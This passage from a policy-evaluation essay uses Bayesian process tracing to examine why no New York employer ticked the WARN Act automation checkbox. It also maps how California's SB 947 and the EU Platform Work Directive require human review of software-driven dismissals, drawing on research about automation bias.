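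Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the study contributed. She then finds that the supervisor's rule defines a "rejected application" in the same unusual way as the study. She judges that this match had a 40% chance if the study contributed and a 10% chance if it didn't, which makes it four times as likely if the study contributed. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies her prior odds of 1 to 1 by 4 and gets 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8. If she had started at 0.1, the same evidence would have raised the probability to only 0.31.

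The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four kinds of test in 1997. They differ in how much passing supports a claim and how much failing weakens it. The percentages below are invented, and the evaluator starts from a probability of 0.5 each time.

| Test | What the evaluator looks for | Chance of finding it if the study contributed | Chance if it didn't | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
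|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The supervisor had been to one of the group's talks | 60% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | Her office received the study before it drafted the rule | 95% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | She wrote in an email that the study had changed her mind | 20% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Doubly decisive | A complete file of her reasons for the rule names the study | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |

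Straw-in-the-wind evidence hardly affects the claim that an intervention contributed, whether or not it is found. The claim must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but many false claims would pass too. Smoking-gun evidence strongly supports the claim when found, but its absence means little because most people don't write emails that would provide it. Doubly decisive evidence would show whether the claim is true, but few offices keep records complete enough to supply it.

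### New York's question about automation

New York State provides a real case to try this on. Its Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act generally requires larger employers to notify the state 90 days before they lay off 250 people, or 25 if those make up a third of a workplace. In January 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed asking these employers about automation as well. The question took effect that March as a single checkbox on a form that employers already had to submit, which Bloomberg Law's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025) called a minimal change.

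An employer that ticks the checkbox for "technological innovation or automation" has to name the technology. Published accounts disagree on how strong the connection to the layoffs has to be. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), the state asks whether technology "contributed" to the layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, write "related to", while TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose* uses "due to".

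In nearly a year, the state received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting almost 28,300 workers, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* None of the employers had ticked the box, which a spokesperson for the state's labor department confirmed to Bloomberg Law for *AI-Related Layoffs Test New York’s Ability to Track Job Losses* (2026). The employers included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, both of which use AI in their operations. In December 2026, Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, still reported no notice that cited AI, but gave no newer count.

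In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would make publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their staff. They would have to estimate how many people lost jobs or hours "in full or in part" because of AI, and how many vacancies they left unfilled (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the labor law*, 2026). In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it.

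### Where the chain broke

Hochul wanted real data on how technology affects workers, but the law firm Littler noted that her proposal didn't explain how the state would use the data. A New York State Senate bill from January 2026, which would write a similar question into the WARN Act itself, is more explicit. It says that publishing the information would inform retraining programmes and guide AI policy. With that filled in, the intended chain looks like this:

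| Link | What happened |
|---|---|
| The state adds the question | It did so in March 2025 |
| Employers that cut many jobs file notices | They filed more than 750 |
| Those that cut jobs because of automation tick the box | None did |
| The state learns which jobs are disappearing | It had no cases to study |
| Officials choose retraining or new rules accordingly | They had no such figures to use |
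| Workers find other jobs and keep some bargaining power | Nobody can tell yet |

The theory of change first visibly breaks between filing a notice and ticking the box. Every later step depended on answers that were never given, so it would be too early to ask whether the policy helped workers.

The form also had limited reach. Thubron, in *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*, reports a union's claim that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses because of new software. The hospital calls the claim inaccurate and says the software is a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Whoever is right, 12 layoffs would normally be too few to require a notice, and an employer that stops hiring doesn't file one either.

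### Why did nobody tick the box?

Employers may have left the boxes blank because automation caused few of these layoffs, because they didn't understand the question, or because they understood it and preferred not to answer.

The count alone is straw-in-the-wind evidence, which hardly helps an evaluator choose between little displacement and employers' reluctance as explanations. Suppose she thinks the two are equally likely, and puts the chance of seeing no ticks at 90% if there was little displacement and 80% if employers were reluctant. Seeing no ticks then raises the probability of little displacement from 50% to only about 53%.

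The sample size is more informative. If automation had contributed to layoffs at 5% of employers, and all 162 in the sample had answered honestly, the chance that none would tick the box would be 0.95¹⁶², or about 1 in 4,000. At 1%, it would be about 1 in 5. This calculation treats employers as independent, but it suggests that if they all answered honestly, automation contributed to layoffs at no more than 1 or 2% of employers.

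Some evidence suggests that AI layoffs were that rare. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes an August survey in which very few firms in New York and northern New Jersey reported layoffs caused by AI, although some had scaled back hiring. This works as a hoop test for whether employers were reluctant to report AI layoffs. Firms have much less to fear from a survey that doesn't publish their names, so if they were mainly hiding AI layoffs from the state, more of them should have admitted them to the bank. Similarly, an OECD survey found that 11% of employers using AI had cut staff over the previous year, and only a fraction of those called AI a major reason, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023*.

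Other evidence makes it harder to believe that AI has displaced few workers, especially in 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, tracks the reasons US employers give for announced job cuts. Giella reports that by the end of November employers had cited AI for 142,393 cuts in 2026, or 21% of the total, compared with 54,694 at the same point in 2025. Most of the New York notices date from the earlier period, when employers cited AI for fewer cuts. A few very large companies could also account for many of the cuts attributed to AI. And some employers may blame AI because it sounds better to investors than admitting they hired too many people.

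A bigger problem for this explanation is that the form's wording, "technological innovation or automation", covers far more than AI, including self-service checkouts, warehouse robots and ordinary accounting software. It is plausible that AI wasn't the main cause of any of these layoffs, but much less plausible that no technology contributed to any of them.

Vague wording could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. National Law Review points out that New York never amended the WARN statute to include the question, so employers may doubt whether they have to answer it, what counts as automation, and whether a contributing cause is enough. Lawyers also read it differently, since Gutstein and Uddin describe the checkbox as mandatory. But if confusion were the only cause, a few cautious employers should have ticked a box they could have left blank. Instead, all 162 resolved their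 doubts in the same direction, which suggests they had a reason to prefer one reading.

Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) gave that reason before the question existed, warning that employers might be reluctant to admit that AI was behind job cuts. Ticking the box could upset a company's remaining staff and give its union a grievance, while leaving it blank seems to have had no consequences for anyone. Employers may not have to lie to leave it blank. In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce. After Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, he said that AI wasn't really the reason, at least not yet. An executive who sincerely believes that can leave the box blank, even if expectations about AI influenced which jobs were cut.

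The most likely explanation is a combination of all three. AI was seldom the main cause of a mass layoff, at least in the first year. The wording allowed employers to treat anything less than a main cause as irrelevant, and they had strong reasons to do so. How much displacement they left out is still unknown.

New York could test this more easily, because a control group is possible at this link, though not for the economy as a whole. The labor department could randomly show half of all employers the present question and the other half a precise one, such as whether software or machines will do any task that the dismissed workers did. If many more employers ticked the box for the precise question, wording would be at least part of the problem. If no employer ticked the box for either question, the department could compare the notices with what the same companies had told investors about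 the same layoffs. If a company credited AI when talking to investors but left the box blank on its notice, that would be strong evidence that it was reluctant to report AI's role.

California may soon offer another comparison. In September 2026 its governor signed a law that applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part". The employer must then state at the top of its notice that the layoff is a technology displacement, and list the job functions it will automate. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date, though Giella gives July. Some large companies will lay people off in both California and New York at once. If they report automation in California but not in New York, low displacement can't explain why they didn't report it in New York.

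### How evaluators confirm their own story

A supporter of the checkbox could still write a flattering contribution story. On this account, the question served its purpose because the blank boxes showed legislators that voluntary honesty wasn't enough, which led them to pass the AI Labor Information Act.

This could be partly true. The state's union federation, the New York State AFL-CIO, supported the act in its *Legislative Alert* (2026) as a complement to WARN and complained that little information was available. But the blank boxes can't explain why the act's sponsor, state senator Michelle Hinchey, wanted a law, because she had introduced an earlier version in 2025, before anyone knew the first year's result. That version included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), she dropped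 the tax because people kept asking where the money would go and she had no good enough answer. The blank boxes might still have helped the act pass, and a smoking gun for that would be a legislator who changed sides after hearing about them.

The evaluator chooses which evidence to look for, estimates how likely it was, and decides when to stop looking. If her employer wants good news, she can be a little generous at each step without being dishonest. Bayesian arithmetic doesn't prevent this, because the percentages are her own judgement, and the arithmetic may make a guess look like a measurement. It helps if she writes down her percentages before collecting the evidence, and if someone who doubts the claim supplies a second set.

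She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Bloomberg Law, Government Technology, National Law Review and Giella all report that no employer ticked the box, but all four describe notices filed with the same department. Suppose she started at even odds and treated each article as independent evidence that was four times as likely if her explanation was true as if it was false. Counting this one fact four times would raise her odds to 256 to 1, making her more than 99% sure.

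Even a sound contribution claim may concern only an interim outcome. Suppose an evaluator proved that the checkbox helped to bring about the AI Labor Information Act, and Hochul signed it. Employers would still have to make honest estimates. The bill's fine of up to $500 a day is for failing to report, so a company that filed on time and estimated that AI had displaced nobody would be difficult to punish. The state would then have to use the figures well, and retraining would have to work, though even the best programmes Weiss described had only a small effect. Gradual disempowerment would also depend on whether the economy still needed the retrained workers ten years later. Passing the law is progress if these later steps succeed, but it doesn't show that the risk has fallen.

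### When a funder should stop

New York's checkbox cost very little, so the state didn't lose much when nobody ticked it. A foundation that paid for a five-year campaign to introduce the same question in other states could lose a great deal more. It can't wait for evidence about disempowerment, but it can watch the early links, and some observations should make it stop:

- No official can name a decision that the answers would change. The foundation could have discovered this in January 2025 with a phone call, and shouldn't pay for data collection until somebody has an answer.
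- Employers leave the box blank long after honest reporting should have produced some ticks. If the foundation expected 5% of employers to tick it, 59 blank answers in a row would have less than a 5% chance of occurring. At New York's rate, that would take between four and five months. The foundation could then pay for one test of clearer wording and stop if that also failed.
- The answers arrive, but a whole legislative session passes and nobody in government uses them.
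- Officials start to cite the blank boxes as proof that automation isn't costing anyone a job. The campaign would then be making the problem harder to address, and the foundation should stop straight away.

If unemployment hasn't changed after a year, that is no reason to stop, because the question would not have affected it that quickly. A well-publicised launch would not be a reason to continue either.

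The foundation should agree on these limits before it pays the first grant. After a year, the campaign will have staff whose salaries depend on the results being read hopefully, and they will always think one more year is reasonable. The foundation could stop the campaign and still work on the subject. If surveys keep finding that firms respond to AI by hiring fewer people, it could move its money from counting layoffs to counting the vacancies that employers no longer fill.

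## A complete map for one case: human review of automated dismissals

Counting lost jobs is hard partly because an employer can deny that software played a part. When software selects a worker for dismissal, there is at least a named person, a date and a decision to examine. The diagnosis is that employers under cost pressure let software decide whom to dismiss, because checking each case takes managers' time that rivals may not pay for. This problem is narrow enough to trace from a legislature to a worker.

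The Verge reported in 2019 that Amazon's software tracked how fast warehouse staff worked and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input. One site in Baltimore had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system.

It is less clear how common this is. The diagnosis is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said they had at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. Such tools include software that only assigns or monitors work, so the survey doesn't show how many employers let software choose whom to dismiss. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, says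 that employers increasingly use AI to raise productivity and save money, but McNerney wrote the bill and had a reason to say so.

### The bill that failed and the one that passed

In September 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, a bill sponsored by the state's union federation, by 28 to 9 in the Senate and 45 to 17 in the Assembly, according to legislative records. The bill would have required employers to warn workers before using software for decisions about their jobs. It would also have barred employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone, or to "deactivate" a gig worker by closing their account.

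Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Senate's *Governor’s Vetoes* (2025), he shared the concern of the bill's author but objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He thought the ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input was too broad, since ratings can help employers reward good staff. He also wanted to see how forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency worked before adding a law. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for listening to the "broad, diverse coalition" against the bill.

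McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the bill did not cover hiring, promotion, job assignments or independent contractors, and it omitted the warnings before use. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* show that legislators later removed workers' right to sue for damages and made enforcement by the Labor Commissioner optional instead of mandatory. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September.

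He did so before January 2027, when the privacy agency's rules on automated decisions start to apply to employers, so nobody could yet have assessed the rules as he had asked. The cuts probably mattered more than that objection, although a year of alarming AI news had also opened a policy window.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, works like this:

- An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee.
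- If it relies on one "primarily", it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.
- In those cases the employee must get a separate written notice that names someone to contact, and can ask for a description of her own data.
- Employers may not use the software to infer protected characteristics such as race, or to predict who will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.
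- Workers whose union agreement explicitly waives the law and protects them from algorithmic management are exempt. So are some systems that employers need in order to meet federal rules or contracts on aircraft, defence and space.
- The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and courts can add other relief, including punitive damages and lawyers' fees.
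- It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

### Europe's rule and its deadline

The European Union started with the workers California left out. Its Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end their contract or account.

| | California's SB 947 | Platform Work Directive |
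|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees | People working through platforms, including the self-employed |
| What the person must do | Corroborate the output if the employer relied on it primarily | Take the decision |
| Who that person must be | Any human | Overseers need competence, training and authority to override |
| Follow-up | None required | The platform evaluates the effects of automated decisions at least every two years |
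| Start | 1 July 2027 | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

The directive is stronger on paper. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's agency for safety at work, adds that platforms should have enough staff for the oversight. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that they must share the evaluation, due every two years, with workers' representatives. But a directive generally binds a private company only once a member state has written it into national law, and most have not. In late November, three had done so and eight, including Germany, had not even published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia were the only four of the 27 member states to meet the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which also lists several countries that already had some of the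 rules.

The European Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to court. Human Rights Watch notes that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays over a different directive, so the threat is real, but enforcement is slow. On deadline day the Commission only urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*.

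A government can also meet the deadline with a minimal law. Estonia chose this option, which pleased the ride-hailing company Bolt. The July draft, as described in dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026), requires a person to "take part" in a dismissal. If the final law uses similar words, a platform could argue that clicking a button counts as taking part. The draft also requires platforms to report regularly on how many workers they have and on those workers' contracts and hours, but dv.ee mentions no duty to report how many accounts they close.

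### From the legislature to the worker

California is the better place to map this case because its legislature has already acted. The end condition is that in 2029 no Californian employee is dismissed on software's recommendation unless a manager has examined the case and was free to reject the recommendation. Working backwards from this condition, we can identify six actors.

| Actor | Required act | Reason to do it | Evidence that it will happen | Likeliest failure |
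|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Require a person to check the software's output | Unions want it, and the governor shares the concern | It passed the law in 2026 | It weakens the law to get it signed |
| Labor Commissioner | Investigate employers and fine those that skip the check | Public duty and pressure from unions | The law permits this but doesn't require it | Staff are busy with unpaid wages |
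| Employer | Give a manager time, evidence and permission to refuse | Avoid penalties and keep good staff | None yet | It denies relying "primarily" on software |
| Software supplier | Show the evidence behind each output and record the review | Customers may need proof that they complied | None, and the law gives suppliers no duties | It sells a one-click confirmation |
| Reviewing manager | Look for signs that the output is wrong, and refuse if it is | Avoid losing a good worker | Mostly discouraging experiments | She agrees because it is quicker |
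| Worker | Ask for her data and complain if it is wrong | Get her job back or clear her name | The notice tells her whom to contact | She never gets a notice |

The Labor Commissioner's office has plenty of other work. On the day Newsom vetoed SB 7, he also vetoed a bill that would have given the office a new process for pursuing unpaid wages, citing ["limited resources and department capacity"]. Unpaid wages are an older and more familiar problem than software, and the office will probably keep treating them as more urgent.

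The penalty is also small. Suppose a careful review takes three hours of a manager's time at $50 an hour. Skipping it saves $150, so a $500 penalty deters the employer only if the chance of paying it is above 30%. Punitive damages or a discrimination case could cost far more, and replacing a good worker is expensive too. An employer who considers those costs will review carefully, but might have done so without the law.

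Employers may also say that the law doesn't apply to them. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies". Most employers who answered researchers' questions about New York's hiring law used a similar phrase to claim that it didn't cover them. California's legislators tried to prevent this by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that software was behind a decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't primarily rely on the software or that it followed the rules.

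A drafting error weakens that protection. The clause applies where software made a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" but leaves out "termination", which appears almost everywhere else in the law. A court would probably read the clause as covering dismissals, since the same sentence later mentions them, but an employer's lawyer will surely raise the omission.

A worker has to suspect that software was used in her dismissal before she can try to show it. If her employer wrongly decides that it didn't rely primarily on the system, she gets no notice and may never ask whether software was involved. Employers don't have to send copies of the notices to the state, so nobody will have a count of them. The worker can complain to the Labor Commissioner. She may also be able to sue under another California statute, which lets employees seek some labour-law penalties on the state's behalf.

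The supplier could strengthen several of these links. If its software logged what the manager opened and for how long, an inspector could tell a real review from a click. Employers that expect to defend themselves in court might pay for such a log, but the supplier also wants to sell to employers that never review anything and would rather not have one.

### Does a reviewer change the decision?

If every other step works, the employer admits that it relied on the software, and a manager reviews the file. The outcome then depends on whether she would notice a mistake and say so.

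Policymakers have relied on human review for years. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. He concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it can make faulty software seem acceptable. Green wanted agencies to prove that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. His review came out before ChatGPT, so newer experiments are a better guide to what managers will do now.

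The study closest to dismissals is about hiring. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people also favoured that group up to 90% of the time. Some followed the advice even though they thought it was poor.

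Those participants were not professionals and no real job was at stake, but faulty AI advice can mislead professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases and advice from a chatbot to 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was sound. The trial was small, but it suggests that a training course for managers won't be enough.

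The effort required to disagree with an AI also affects human review. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A manager who can confirm a dismissal with one click but must write a page to refuse it is in much the same position as the people who had to make corrections.

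Paying people to be right doesn't seem to remove the problem. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and secretly varied whether an AI assistant was correct. In their first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. The pattern persisted in later experiments that added time pressure, or payment and feedback. But reviewing a personnel file is very different from solving a puzzle, and a manager may know things about a worker that the software doesn't.

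Some evidence suggests that such knowledge matters. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, uses a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received an algorithm's bail recommendation in randomly chosen cases. The judge's cash bail decisions were no more accurate with the recommendation than without it, but they were more accurate than the algorithm's recommendations would have been on their own. Someone with her own information and a duty to decide can add something. A supervisor who has worked beside the person she is reviewing resembles that judge more than a human resources clerk at head office does.

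None of these experiments involved managers deciding whether to dismiss real staff. The closest evidence is a court case against Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and argued that its employees had reviewed the decisions. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam, applying Europe's data protection law, found that this review was not much more than a symbolic act. Judges can sometimes recognise a nominal review, but only after a driver has lost the work and found a lawyer.

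SB 947 doesn't do much to prevent nominal reviews. The manager's task is to "corroborate", which encourages her to look for reasons to agree, and she is allowed to use the same data that produced the output. If the software scored a waiter badly because of customer ratings, she could read the customers' reviews, find the same complaints and confirm his dismissal. The law doesn't require her to be trained or to be independent of whoever wants the staff cut.

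Suppose software recommends 200 dismissals and 40 are mistakes. A manager who catches a quarter of the mistakes saves ten jobs. The other 30 people receive a notice stating that a human reviewed and corroborated the decision, and some will give up contesting their dismissal because of that statement. This would be a workplace example of Green's worry that faulty software will seem acceptable.

A better procedure might raise that figure above a quarter. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before relying on AI advice, for instance by deciding before they saw it, reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than giving them explanations did. People liked those designs least, so employers are unlikely to adopt them unprompted. The Labor Commissioner could act on this finding by announcing before July 2027 that the office will look more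 favourably on reviews in which the manager recorded her own view before seeing the software's recommendation and used evidence the software hadn't. The announcement would cost little and give employers a safe way to comply, though it wouldn't bind a court.

### What a working review would leave alone

If all of this worked, fewer people would lose their jobs by mistake. Managers would keep practising how to judge someone's work, and a person could be asked to explain each dismissal. In Moon and Boudreaux's terms, a human would still belong to every coalition that can dismiss an employee.

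The software would still determine whose file the manager opened, and it could still set the pace of work and assign the shifts that led to the poor score. A manager can confirm that a worker missed his target without asking whether the target was reasonable.

The law also protects people only while employers want to employ them, so it would do little about gradual disempowerment. A company could replace a whole department with AI after a director had carefully reviewed the decision. If reviews are expensive, they add slightly to the cost of employing a person instead of software, although wages matter far more. A union could still use the law as a precedent when it asks for a human decision on shifts or pay. That would need a new theory of change with its own steps that could fail, and success with dismissals would be only modest evidence that it would work.

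### Two observations that would show the map to be wrong

According to the map, the reviewing manager is the link most likely to fail. A large employer whose reviews are done at head office could test this by mixing in 50 invented cases with unjustified recommendations to dismiss. If reviewers rejected at least 40 of these recommendations while still confirming most of the justified dismissals, the map would be wrong about its most important link. Campaigners should then work on enforcement, or on workers the law doesn't cover, instead of the design of reviews.

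The other observation would test the diagnosis. Suppose a retail chain orders half its warehouses, chosen at random, to cut labour costs and leaves the other budgets unchanged. If cost pressure is the cause, the share of dismissals that start with a software recommendation should rise more in the warehouses making cuts. If it rises just as much in the others, something else is probably responsible, perhaps that managers find it easier to let software deliver bad news. Higher penalties would then do little, and a rule that a named manager must explain each dismissal to the worker in person might do more.
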